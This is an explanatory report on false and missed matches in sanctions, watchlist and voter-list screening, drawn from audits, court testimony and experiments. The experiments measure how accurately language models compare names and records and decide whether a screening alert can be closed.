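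An alert on this entry can be a true match only if someone is using the alias again, so practically every real customer it flags is innocent. Yet a careful analyst may be unable to close the alert. The written policy in Huyut's experiment, for example, would not allow it, because the names are the same and the entry has no date of birth that could conflict with the customer's. The only other detail is the address, and a different address doesn't rule out a match because people move. OFAC's first step would at least have directed the firm to the Commerce Department, which keeps the list and could correct it.

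Other companies cleared him. The stock exchange Nasdaq stopped a share sale, asked for further proof of his California address and then let the sale go through. The delivery company DHL released a parcel after seeing his passport. Byrne's essay gives one side of the dispute with Apple and does not establish whether a person or a program concluded that he "fully" matched. But the list entry was the same each time, and the different outcomes suggest that it mattered less than whether someone at the company was willing to make a decision.

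### False alerts across whole systems

Vendors of screening software often say that 90% or more of alerts are false. The base rates in the previous section make that figure plausible, and it may even be too low, but confirming it requires a count of alerts from a source with no commercial interest. Official sources in Europe and Britain come close to providing such a count, but none does.

In its impact assessment for new rules on instant payments, the European Commission listed a high rate of payments rejected over false sanctions hits as one of four obstacles to their wider use. A bank can hold an ordinary transfer while an analyst looks at the alert, but an instant payment has to reach the recipient within seconds, so a false alert becomes a failed payment. Hearst reported in *Commissioner McGuinness promises new instant payment rules* that the commissioner responsible said "the vast majority"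 of flagged cross-border payments were false positives. This statement supports the vendors' general point but doesn't confirm their percentage.

The Commission's proposed remedy, announced in *Payments*, was for banks to check their own clients against EU sanctions lists at least daily instead of screening each instant payment. A bank knows its client's date of birth, while a payment message may contain little more than a name. When a client shares a listed person's name, the bank can also resolve the alert once, whereas payment screening might raise it again with every transfer.

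*Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that 70% of the firms that filed the regulator's financial-crime return for 2024–25 used automated screening, and 81% screened their customers repeatedly. Among these firms, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. Staff at those firms had judged every alert they resolved to be false.

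These figures count firms, though, while most vendors' claims are about alerts. A small investment adviser counts as much as a national bank, and the few firms that did find true matches may have handled a large share of all alerts. The figures show that a typical firm can screen for years without a true match, but they do not give the share of alerts that are false across the country. The data needed to calculate that share probably exist, since the FCA found that firms commonly report true matches and false positives to their own managers. In the United States, OFAC asks firms in its sixth step to report the property they freeze and the transactions they reject. Firms keep the records of the alerts they closed, and OFAC sees those records only if it requests them.

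A firm that finds no true match may still have listed customers. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, the FCA has tested firms' screening systems with a synthetic data set since 2022. Because the regulator knows which test names should raise an alert, it can see what each system misses. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) reports that some firms failed to find even exact matches with the UK list. According to A-Team Insight, the names some firms' systems missed included single-word names, names containing digits and names longer than the system's character limit. The FCA also found that staff had closed alerts for true matches.

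False positives have been examined less precisely. In its 2023 review, quoted by Comsure, the FCA found that some systems were so sensitive that they overwhelmed staff with alerts, and that some firms did not know whether they had too many false positives.

Even in a complete count of alerts, the number of false ones would depend on who classified them. If an analyst wrongly confirms a match and the customer gives up, the firm records a true match. Unless Apple has since changed its decision on Byrne, its statistics would count him as a correctly identified restricted party.

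## Travel, immigration and voter lists: audits and court testimony

Government watchlists are better documented than bank screening, because auditors can demand an agency's figures and judges can question its officials. The US examples below, from air travel, immigration and elections, involve conventional matching software, so they show what kinds of cases a language model would receive if an agency used one to review the software's matches.

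### The terrorist watchlist, 2003–2006

In December 2003 the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI administers, began merging the US government's terrorist lists into one. Border officers, visa officers and police search this list. Airlines received two extracts, the No Fly List of people who may not board and the Selectee List of people who need extra screening. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how often these searches picked out the wrong person.

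GAO could not establish a total. When a search produced a hit, the agency or airline first compared birth dates or other details, dismissed the obvious mismatches, and generally kept no usable count of them. It sent the apparent matches and doubtful cases to the center, which received tens of thousands between December 2003 and January 2006. About half turned out to be different people with the same name as someone on the list, or a similar one.

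That half is a share of the cases left after a first review. The false share of the original hits was almost certainly higher, since the review was meant to remove false ones. Misidentified people were probably a very small share of all travellers. Border officers handled 431 million crossings in fiscal 2005, and domestic flights carried 658 million passengers in a year.

Most of the errors came from similar names, because agencies and airlines set their software to match broadly. Poor list data also contributed. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general found duplicate records and records with missing fields.

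Misidentified air passengers usually had to queue at the ticket counter because they could not get a boarding pass online or at a kiosk, and some missed their flights. At the border, officers took travellers aside for questioning that could last several hours, and some travellers complained that they could not call their families during that time. Possible No Fly matches also caused two international flights to be diverted, in December 2004 and May 2005. Both times the passenger was the wrong person, and everyone on board was delayed.

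The agencies could not solve this just by requiring closer matches. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2007) found that screening had also missed listed people, some of whom had flown or entered the country before anyone identified them.

### Why taking a name off the list does not help a namesake

Some people who complain about a watchlist are on it and should not be, and the government can remove them. Others only share a name with someone on the list, whose entry has to stay. In 2005 the center finished work on 112 complaints. Of these, 85 came from people who were on the list, and the center removed 31 of them. Only 19 came from misidentified people, because the screening agencies handled thousands of such complaints themselves.

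Someone who shares a listed person's name needs a record that tells the two apart. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) kept a "cleared list" of people who had sent in identity documents. More than 30,000 people had applied by December 2005, and TSA had added the great majority. The list shortened the wait at the airport counter, but did not always remove the need to go there. Each airline did its own name matching, and some used the cleared list better than others. People on the list still complained of delays. According to GAO, TSA had done little to check how well airlines matched similar names until a special inspection in 2008.

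From February 2006, once US Customs and Border Protection officers had established that a traveller was not the listed person, they noted this in the agency's own database. The traveller did not have to do anything. By September, officers had made more than 10,300 such notes, which had prevented more than 7,200 unnecessary inspections.

### Secure Flight: birth dates and redress numbers

TSA took over the matching from the airlines between January 2009 and November 2010, under a programme called Secure Flight. TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008) sets out the rules. The first draft would have made airlines ask passengers for their date of birth and gender but let them decline to answer. The final rule required passengers to give both, along with their full name.

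According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), every list record that Secure Flight used had a date of birth, unlike the Sean Byrne entry on the export-control list. However, Secure Flight accepts any date within a set range of the one on the list, which weakens the check. TSA has not published the range. If it were one year either way, and namesakes' birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, about 1 in 30 namesakes would count as a match, compared with 1 in 21,900 if the dates had to be identical.

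A narrower date range misses more listed people. Before the launch, a contractor tested the system on an invented passenger list and watchlist, and accepted a wider range of dates as matches than the system did. By that standard, the system missed some listed people. TSA's intelligence staff reviewed the misses, judged the risk acceptable, and concluded that a wider range would cause too many false alarms.

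Secure Flight works in stages:

1. Software scores each passenger against the list and picks out possible matches.
2. It clears any of them who gave a valid redress number, explained below.
3. Analysts review the rest, sometimes using classified sources.
4. If a possible match to certain lists remains, the airline may not issue a boarding pass. The passenger has to show identity documents at the airport, and the airline sends new details to TSA or calls for help.
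5. TSA tells the airline to issue a normal boarding pass, to issue one marked for extra screening, or to refuse.

A redress number connects a passenger to an entry on the cleared list. To get one, a traveller applies to the Department of Homeland Security's redress office with identity documents. If the office finds that they are not the person on the watchlist, it adds them to the cleared list, and they enter their number whenever they book a flight. This does not help people who forget to enter the number or don't know the scheme exists. About 135,000 people were on the cleared list in February 2014.

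GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) published the programme's results as the range of its monthly figures:

| | Fiscal 2012 | Fiscal 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic passengers whom the software matched | 0.08–0.12% | 0.07–0.09% |
| Passengers wrongly matched after identity checks | 0.0015–0.0023% | 0.0017–0.0026% |
| Valid redress numbers that the software cleared | 99.57–99.99% | 99.78–99.99% |

A companion audit, also called *Secure Flight* (2014), put passenger numbers at about 2 million a day. If 0.002% were wrongly matched, that would be about 40 people a day, or 15,000 a year. The software's match rate of about 0.1% would give some 2,000 possible matches a day. If nearly all of those were false, the later checks cleared about 98% of them, for a pass-through rate of roughly 2%. This estimate is rough because the two rates may not cover the same flights and lists.

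These percentages are not directly comparable with the "about half" of 2006, because they are shares of all passengers and the earlier figure was a share of referred cases. Calculating Secure Flight's precision from them would also require the number of true matches. The percentages omit some errors as well. TSA counted people wrongly matched to the No Fly and Selectee Lists, but it had no such information for a larger list it had added in 2011 or for its lists of passengers who fit certain travel patterns.

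TSA knew less about the listed people it had missed. When GAO asked for all known matching errors, TSA took more than six months to compile a list, and it still left out some errors that TSA's own review board had discussed. In one error the board had recorded, the software failed to recognise members of the programme for low-risk travellers who had booked with titles such as "Senator" or "the Honorable".

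Across all screening agencies, the redress office sent 2,058 applications to the Terrorist Screening Center in fiscal 2011–2013, mostly because the names were close or exact matches. The center confirmed that 1,333 of these applicants were listed and removed about 95 of them. TSA-related complaints alone numbered about 20,000, and only a tenth were close enough matches to send on.

The office cut its average handling time from about 100 days to 42 during fiscal 2014. Appeals by people whom the center had confirmed took an average of 276 days, although the letter to applicants promised an answer in 60.

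### Student records, spring 2025

In spring 2025, thousands of foreign students in the United States learned that the government had terminated their records in SEVIS, the database that shows schools whether a student is meeting the terms of a visa. The government did not explain how it had chosen them. On 29 April, Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), in a case brought by a student, Akshar Patel. The main source is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

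ICE had run the students' names through the National Crime Information Center, a national police database. Watson and the government's lawyer gave these numbers:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Students whose names ICE searched | just under 1.3 million |
| First hits | over 16,000 |
| After a reduction that Watson did not explain | 13,900 |
| After further checks, and sent to the State Department | just over 6,400 |
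| Had a valid visa, which the State Department revoked | over 3,000 |
| Wrong-person matches that a later check found | 23 |

Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with contractors, searched the names in batches over two to three weeks. They then checked whether each student was the person in the police record. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) attributes the drop from 16,000 hits to 6,400 to the removal of false matches. If that explains the whole drop, about 60% of the first hits matched the wrong person. But Watson mentioned the identity check as only one part of the analysis, so the share may be lower.

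The 23 remaining errors are 0.4% of the 6,400. The government counted them itself, in a check it finished only after terminating the records. If the count is right, ICE had identified nearly everyone correctly, and its main mistake was what it concluded from a hit.

Watson agreed that the database includes missing persons and people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged. Patel's entry came from a reckless-driving citation for speeding. The record showed that the case had been dismissed. According to the judge, Patel had told the government about it at least twice. He would have been flagged under any name because the police record was his own. By the test in the first section, his case is not a lexical error, but the 23 wrong-person matches probably are.

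Accounts differ on how closely anyone looked at such details. Watson testified that his staff had examined each record and sorted the hits by charge and outcome. A CNN report carried by KION described the identity check as the only individual review. The emails about Patel's batch of 735 students fit that description better:

- At 4:58 pm on 1 April, Watson sent the list to the State Department for any action it thought appropriate.
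- At 3:35 pm the next day, the department returned it in two groups. It asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of the first group. The second, which included Patel, had no valid visas to revoke, so it asked for the termination of their SEVIS records.
- Fifteen minutes later, an official in Watson's division ordered the termination of everyone in both groups.

Fifteen minutes for 735 people is a little over a second each. Patel's record then gave the reason as failure to maintain his status, with a criminal hit or a revoked visa. The government's lawyer conceded that this was the wrong option and that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. The lawyer described a termination as a "red flag" for schools to follow up, but acknowledged that some schools had stopped students from attending classes. Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities to ask them to check.

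Patel's lawyer said there were about 60 cases nationwide, with hundreds of plaintiffs. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the plaintiffs in one of these cases, in Michigan, stated in their complaint that none of them had ever been charged with a crime in the United States. Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reported that judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases before it began restoring records in late April.

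Reyes commented, without ruling on the point, that everyone could agree the process had been "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision without adequate reasons. ABC News (2025) reported that she did not decide Patel's request that day, after hearing that he still had his student status and faced no immediate threat of deportation. She told the two sides to agree on wording that would protect him. A new ICE policy dated 26 April did not list a hit in the police database as a specific ground for terminating records, but it allowed the agency to terminate them for other reasons.

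### Voter lists: Crosscheck

Interstate Crosscheck, a programme run by Kansas, compared voter lists from many states to find people registered in two of them. It matched registrations by first name, last name and date of birth, which Goel and colleagues had found unreliable in their study of double voting.

In the same study, Goel and colleagues tested what would happen if states acted on the matches. They used the lists that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa, in which many records included the last four digits of a Social Security number. Two different people have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so the digits distinguish most people who share a name and birthday. The researchers then checked voting records to see which registrations had been used to vote.

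Researchers applied a rule that had been suggested to states: when two registrations match on name and date of birth, cancel the older one. They estimated that this would impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

The rule can harm two kinds of voters. When the registrations belong to namesakes, it cancels one person's only registration. When both belong to one person who has moved, it may cancel the one that person still uses. An extra identifier such as the four digits would protect the namesakes but not the person who moved. The 300 votes would be at risk but might not all be lost, because some of those voters might notice in time and register again. The ratio could be too low, because an audit suggested that some apparent double votes were clerical errors in the voting records.

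### Voter lists: citizenship checks

More recently, states have looked for noncitizens on their voter lists using SAVE, a federal service originally built to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the federal government began letting states upload voter lists in bulk and search by Social Security number as well as name and date of birth. Searching by Social Security number should produce fewer wrong-person matches than Crosscheck did.

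In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state announced that a check of more than 18 million registered voters had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or 0.015%. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, then found that about a quarter of the voters flagged there had already given the state proof of citizenship.

Those results do not separate wrong-person matches from outdated records. A person who becomes a citizen may still appear as a noncitizen in an older federal file. Better name matching would not prevent that mistake, because the record belongs to the right person but is out of date. Texas counties wrote to flagged voters and gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship before cancelling a registration. The notice protects voters who open the letter and can find the documents.

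### Identifiers, reviewers and the order of events

| Check | Details compared | Who reviewed a hit | When the action came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines before Secure Flight | Mainly names | Airline staff, then officials | The passenger waited during the review |
| Secure Flight | Full name, birth date, gender, redress number | TSA analysts | After the review, though the passenger might have to wait |
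| Student records | Names, then other details that Watson did not list | ICE staff and contractors | After an identity check, but before the check that found 23 errors |
| Crosscheck removal rule | First and last name, birth date | Nobody | At once |
| Texas citizenship check | Name, birth date, government number | County officials and the voter | After 30 days without proof |

Adding identifiers reduced wrong-person matches, but what happened to the people who were flagged depended as much on whether the agency asked questions before acting. A passenger whom Secure Flight wrongly matches usually loses some time at the airport. ICE's identity check was accurate by the government's own count, yet students had to go to court because ICE acted before asking them or their schools anything.

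The same distinction matters for a language model. If ICE had asked a perfect model only whether each of the 6,400 pairs of records described the same person, the model would have changed 23 answers and correctly confirmed Patel as a match.

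## Experiments: language models comparing two names or records

The simplest screening job for a language model is to compare two names, or two records, and judge whether they belong to the same party. The miss rate and the false-match rate (the share of non-matching pairs it calls matches) describe how well it does this. A model can lower its miss rate by answering "same" more often, or its false-match rate by answering "same" less often, so either rate means little without the other.

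### Company names and addresses

Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries in Western Europe, North America and Oceania. They paired each of these 689 strings with four others: an unrelated string, a similar one for a different party, a legitimate variant, and an exact copy. For the listed NPC International, the similar name was NVC International and the legitimate variant was N.P.C. Int'l. They gave all 2,756 pairs to each of eight models, a larger and a smaller one from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon.

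The best conventional method applied the replacement rules for abbreviations and then a weighted ratio, which picks from several fuzzy scores. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised 92% fewer false positives than this method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models found as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

The models' gain in detection depends on the method they are compared with. They found 40% more matches than the average of four simpler fuzzy methods on unprocessed text. Applying the replacement rules first cut that lead to about 17%, and using the weighted ratio cut it to 11%. In every comparison, the larger models produced about 90% fewer false positives. A short list of abbreviations can therefore provide much of a model's benefit in matching terms such as "Ltd" and "Int'l", but it does little to distinguish NPC from NVC.

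The test data define NVC International as a different organisation from NPC, but it is less clear that a screener should separate them. On a real payment, the same spelling could be a typing error or NPC's attempt to avoid detection. A score near zero leaves no room for those possibilities, so some of the fall in false positives comes from treating a name with one changed letter as a different company.

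GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the similar names and the legitimate variants in batches of about 25, which the researchers reviewed. They left GPT-4o out of the main comparison so that no model would judge names it had written. This only partly helps, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and may also produce and accept the same kinds of variants.

The test also leaves out the cases that cause the most trouble. It excludes personal names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, which Allen and Hatfield considered outside their scope. All the strings use the Latin alphabet, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian are the most common original languages on the lists. Every exact copy counts as a true match, so the test contains no namesakes. The 92% figure therefore does not measure how a model would have handled Sergio Ramirez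 or Sean Byrne.

### What the cascade saves and what it skips

In a separate timing test with 400 comparisons, the larger models averaged 0.450 seconds per comparison, while the fuzzy methods took about 7 milliseconds for all 400. Allen and Hatfield's cascade sends a pair to the model only if its fuzzy score is between 45 and 98. This cut the average to 0.248 seconds, or 0.124 with the fastest of the larger models, with almost no change in accuracy.

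| Method | A million comparisons, one after another |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy matching | about 18 seconds |
| Larger model on every pair | 5.2 days |
| Cascade, average larger model | 2.9 days |
| Cascade, fastest larger model | 1.4 days |

A bank could run many comparisons at once, but it would pay for each. Allen and Hatfield expect that payments, which need an answer almost immediately, will require something like a cascade, while account opening and lending may be able to use models more freely.

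The cascade may save less time in practice. Half the pairs in the main test were exact copies or unrelated strings, and the cascade can settle most of those without a model. If the timing test had the same mix, those easy pairs account for most of the time saved. A bank's quick search for candidates would already have removed the unrelated ones. Allen and Hatfield also chose the bounds of 45 and 98 from results on their own test data, and they suggest that firms set theirs from their own screening history.

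For personal names, both bounds could do harm. Two different people with exactly the same name score 100, so the cascade treats them as a match. A name in Cyrillic and its Latin spelling share no characters, so a fuzzy method that does not transliterate first would score them near 0, and the cascade would discard the pair. In both cases the cascade bypasses the model where knowledge beyond spelling would be most useful.

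### Full records: OpenSanctions Pairs

Bank records usually contain more than a name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Most labels come from OpenSanctions' analysts, who look for duplicate entries when they combine sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. A broad search selects the pairs they see, so even the non-matching records tend to look alike.

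One pair is two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers and different fathers, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1. The matcher weighs 18 features, including name similarity, dates and identity numbers, but the shared name and country outweighed the differences. Confusing these two men would not flag an innocent person, because both are on the list, but the same weighting would flag an innocent bank customer who shares a listed person's name.

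Smith and colleagues compared this matcher with nine language models on samples of the pairs. They report mainly F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o reached 99% and the rule matcher 91%, which looks respectable until one learns that a program answering "same" every time would score 87%. About 77% of the pairs are true matches, so that answer is usually right. The two error rates, calculated here from the published results, show a much wider gap:

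| Method | False-match rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule matcher | 62% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

Some of these rates are based on few cases. Smith and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs, and its 6% rate represents about ten false matches. The differences among the last few models in the table are therefore uncertain, but the differences between GPT-4o and either the rule matcher or Claude 3 Haiku are far too large to be due to chance.

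Opus 4.5 made the fewest false matches but missed more true matches than GPT-4o. If these rates carried over to the invented bank in the earlier arithmetic, with 99 true alerts and 19,998 false ones, GPT-4o would keep 98 of the true alerts and leave about 780 false ones open. Opus 4.5 would keep 91 and leave about 520. It would spare analysts about 37 false alerts for each additional listed customer it missed, a trade that a bank facing strict liability would probably refuse. Precision would be 11% with GPT-4o and 15% with Opus 4.5, although both had a precision of about 99% in the test.

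### Threshold, prompt and automatic labels

The rule matcher's 62% depends partly on its threshold. Smith and colleagues tuned the threshold on 2,000 pairs and counted any score above 0.15 as a match. They attribute the resulting errors to OpenSanctions' preference for catching every possible match and leaving the rest to analysts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches but more misses, so the table shows only one of the matcher's possible results. No sensible threshold, however, would have separated the two Khalid Mehmoods, because the matcher scored that pair at 0.98.

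The prompt also pushed the models toward answering "same". Smith and colleagues instructed them to look for conflicts rather than similarities, to treat missing facts as normal, and to answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. Under those instructions, two records with the same name and nothing else to compare count as a match. This policy is defensible for sanctions and close to the written policy in Huyut's experiment, but it makes a high false-match rate hard to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku may have overlooked conflicts in half the non-matching pairs, or it may have answered "same" by default whenever a conflict was not obvious.

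Changing the prompt can shift the balance between false matches and misses. When Smith and colleagues let a program rewrite the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the false-match rate fell from 37% to about 6%, and the miss rate rose from 1.3% to 6%. Rewriting the prompt made almost no difference for Opus 4.5. When looking for conflicts, models sometimes treated a one-digit difference in a date or identity number as proof that two records described different people, where an experienced analyst would suspect a typing error.

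Automatic labels probably make the miss rates look too low. About a third of the pairs compare linking records, such as one that connects a politician to an office, rather than people or companies. When an analyst merges two records of the same politician, the software also merges the matching links and labels them "same". All of these pairs are therefore matches, so they increase the number of true matches without affecting the false-match rate. If Opus 4.5 got all of them right, it missed about 14% of the true matches among the pairs that analysts judged, compared with 8% of all true matches.

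The labels can also be wrong, because the analysts often worked from incomplete records. Models may have seen some of the public source lists in training. Correcting for either problem would probably not close the gap between the best models and the rule matcher. OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) introduced a successor to that matcher, a rule-based algorithm called logic-v2, which its developers say reduces false positives and handles names across scripts better. A later notice, OpenSanctions' *Adopt logic-v2 as the API default result scoring algorithm*, set out plans to make it the default. Smith and colleagues did not test logic-v2, so the advantage of language models over current rules is unknown and may be smaller than the gap they found.

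### Names in other scripts

Smith and colleagues found that language models made many of their remaining errors on names written in different scripts. Only 3.8% of the pairs in their data combine a Latin-script name with a non-Latin one, so a model could get all of those wrong and still score 96% overall.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, studied the effect of script directly. They used 601 people from Wikidata, a public database, each with a main name and a second one, such as a birth name or pseudonym. Both names had an established spelling in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked a model whether the two names belonged to the same person, changing only the script. For each person, they also asked about someone else's name, usually someone with the same occupation.

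The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This table gives the share of same-person pairs that it recognised:

| Script of the two names | Question in Marathi | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| Both Devanagari | 8.5% | 28.2% |
| Devanagari, then Latin | 29.4% | 61.3% |
| Latin, then Devanagari | 35.0% | 66.0% |
| Both Latin | 35.1% | 56.3% |

Qwen correctly rejected at least 98% of the different-person pairs in every row. When the question was in Marathi, it missed most true matches even in Latin script. Part of the reason is that the paired names were not simply spelling variants of one name, and some pairs can be recognised only by someone who knows the pseudonym. That does not explain the drop in Devanagari, which also appeared among pairs whose Latin forms were very similar (32.1% in Latin script against 10.8% in Devanagari).

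The mixed rows matter most for screening, because a list entry in Latin letters often has to match a record in a local script. Qwen did about as well on these rows as on two Latin names, or better when the question was in English. It did worst when both names were in Devanagari. A test on 374 of the same people in Malayalam, a south Indian language with its own script, had a similar result. Qwen recognised 5.3% of the pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8% in Latin.

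Gopal and colleagues tried five schemes for automatically transliterating names before the comparison, and none reliably improved the results. Substituting the established Latin spelling did restore the better results, but the schemes produced that spelling for fewer than 5% of names. Qwen seems to need a spelling it has seen before, which a bank will not have for most of its customers.

### A misplaced threshold

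Qwen recognised only 8.5% of true matches, but its internal scores usually ranked true matches above non-matches. The model assigns one score to "yes" and another to "no". Gopal and colleagues subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score to get a margin. The model answers "same person" when the margin is above zero. On Devanagari names with a question in Marathi, a randomly chosen true match had a higher margin than a randomly chosen non-match about 95% of the time. Most true matches still had margins below zero, so the cutoff was too high to recognise them.

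The researchers tested this by adding one constant to every margin, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. They chose the constant on one set of people and tried it on 120 others:

| | True matches recognised | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| After adding the constant | 80.8% | 5.0% |

A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity estimates how much the model has worked out but does not use in its answer. The constant recovered 87% of the difference in accuracy between the original answers and that classifier. Qwen also ranked pairs slightly better in Latin script, so misplaced thresholds did not account for everything.

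The ranking task was fairly easy, however. Most of the non-matching names looked quite different, and a classifier that used only five measures of spelling and length did as well as the one trained on Qwen's internal activity. When Gopal and colleagues chose non-matches with more similar names, where these existed, the spelling classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 80%, while a classifier trained on internal activity stayed above 90%. Qwen's internal activity therefore contained useful information beyond the spelling, but the 95% would not apply to a bank's alerts, which consist mostly of similar names.

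Other models made the opposite error, accepting too many names that didn't match. Google's small Gemma 2 recognised 91.8% of true matches in Devanagari but also accepted about three-quarters of the non-matches. A bank using Qwen's answers would miss listed people, while one using Gemma's would stop innocent people. Testing either model in English with names in Latin script could mislead the bank about these errors. Adjusting the threshold for a match requires the model's scores and pairs in the relevant language whose correct answers are known. Commercial providers rarely supply those scores, as Dasanaike notes in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026).

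### Newer models searching a list

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. By October 2026, Dasanaike was testing GPT-6 Luna, which supersedes GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Pro; Claude Opus 4.8, which supersedes Opus 4.5; and Qwen3.8, which supersedes Qwen2.5. But newer models don't always make fewer errors, so the old error rates are not necessarily too high. GPT-4o made fewer errors on OpenSanctions Pairs than the newer Opus 4.5. On another task that depends on names, guessing the race of American voters, Dasanaike found GPT-6 Luna less accurate than GPT-4o in all four states tested.

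Dasanaike also tested a task closer to real screening, in which software searches a whole list that may not contain the right record. One of the systems was fuzzylink, which has GPT-5.2 label a selection of pairs and then trains a statistical model on those labels. For a fifth of the searches, Dasanaike removed the true match and counted how often the system returned a wrong record instead of nothing.

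| Method | North Carolina voters, by name and birth year | Names across languages, by name alone |
|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink with GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| fastLink, a Fellegi-Sunter program | 1.8% | 88.4% |
| Splink | 8.8% | 88.2% |
| Jaro-Winkler | 4.5% | 42.6%, after transliteration |

The voter searches covered a million records, and all four methods found between 92% and 95% of the true matches. With clean records and a birth year, the language model was only slightly better than fastLink, making about three fewer wrong links in 400 searches.

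The second column averages results for people, organisations and places. Each search compared a name in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish with a list of 10,000 English names. The model helped much more here, but it still returned a wrong name in nearly 30% of the searches that should have found nothing, and it missed about 42% of the true matches. Because true matches are rare in a bank's searches, false matches would far outnumber them.

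Adding facts to each record helped more than improving the name comparison. In a separate test on place names, where every search had a true match, fuzzylink's F1 was 51% with the name alone and 93% when the records also included the country and region. Huyut, whose experiment used Turkish spellings of listed people's names, also gave the models a date of birth.

### Identical names

Personal details, as well as dates and numbers, can distinguish people who share a name. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) gives the example of old friends who, when asked which Stephen they mean, would mention his school or a former girlfriend rather than his tax number. Unlike conventional matchers, language models can use this kind of description. OpenSanctions reports that its experiments with these models are already changing what data it collects.

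Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, measured how much short descriptions help language models judge whether two names from historical sources refer to the same person. The people came from the history of the Mongol Empire and its neighbours. The five models, which could decline to answer, were Gemini 3.7 Flash, the small open model Qwen3-8B and three versions of GPT-5.6. Five pairs consisted of different people with identical names. From the names alone, the models got none of the 25 answers right. With a short description of each person's dates, family or office, they got 24 right and declined to answer once.

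The zero out of 25 makes the models look worse than they were, because Chen and Zhang counted declining to answer as wrong. Gemini and two of the GPT-5.6 versions were right every time they gave a definite answer from names alone, so they must have declined on all five identical pairs. In screening, declining would mean sending the alert to a person, which is the right decision when there is nothing else to compare. Qwen3-8B never declined, and judged each of the five pairs to be the same person.

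Its other mistakes suggest that a shared or similar name can override better evidence. On 108 pairs, Qwen3-8B was right 94% of the time when given only the descriptions and 88% when given the names too. The overall drop could be chance, but all 13 errors with names were false matches, and the model had classified ten of those pairs correctly without the names. In four cases, its written explanation described a conflict between the two people but it still answered "same", so someone checking only the explanations would have missed the errors.

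The information accompanying a name can also mislead a model. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, compared 372 borderline pairs of author records using names, journals, paper titles and shared co-authors. They gave the same verdict on only 42% of the pairs, and both gave a confident match for only seven. One of those seven was wrong, because Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim are different people who had worked with the same colleagues. Their given names should have told them apart, but both models gave more weight to the shared colleagues.

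## Experiments: language models deciding whether to close an alert

The tests in the previous section were about whether two names or records belong to the same party. A bank handling an alert must instead decide whether it has enough evidence to let the customer through, and the answer can differ. Sean Byrne, the developer whom Apple refused, is almost certainly not the party on the export-control list, but nothing in the entry rules him out, so under a strict policy an analyst would escalate his alert.

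Policies favor escalation because wrongly closing an alert can put the bank in breach of sanctions law. The analyst can close a case only after clearing every alert on the customer, since one open alert sends it to level 2. So a model that is good at guessing whether a match is real can still do this job badly if it closes alerts just because a match is unlikely.

### Huyut's test

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, found no earlier test of this decision that used public data, included a written policy, and measured both kinds of error. The new test uses 12,200 synthetic customers and a watchlist of 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Each entry has at least one date of birth and one name in Latin letters.

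Of these customers, 1,200 are listed people. Some have their exact listed name or an alias. Others have a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, a Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic one, a changed word order or a missing part, or typing errors. Half have a date of birth that agrees with the list. The other half have a small slip that the policy tolerates, such as a swapped day and month. The remaining 11,000 customers are innocent and fall into three groups:

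- namesakes, born at least five years away from every listed date;
- near-name customers, who have a listed person's date of birth but a different, similar-looking surname;
- a general population with random dates of birth.

Fuzzy matching alone raised 5,823 alerts, and adding embeddings brought the total to 7,383. Three open-weight models then reviewed each alert separately under the 291-word policy. A bank can run open-weight models on its own computers, which matters in Turkey, where banks must keep their information systems in the country.

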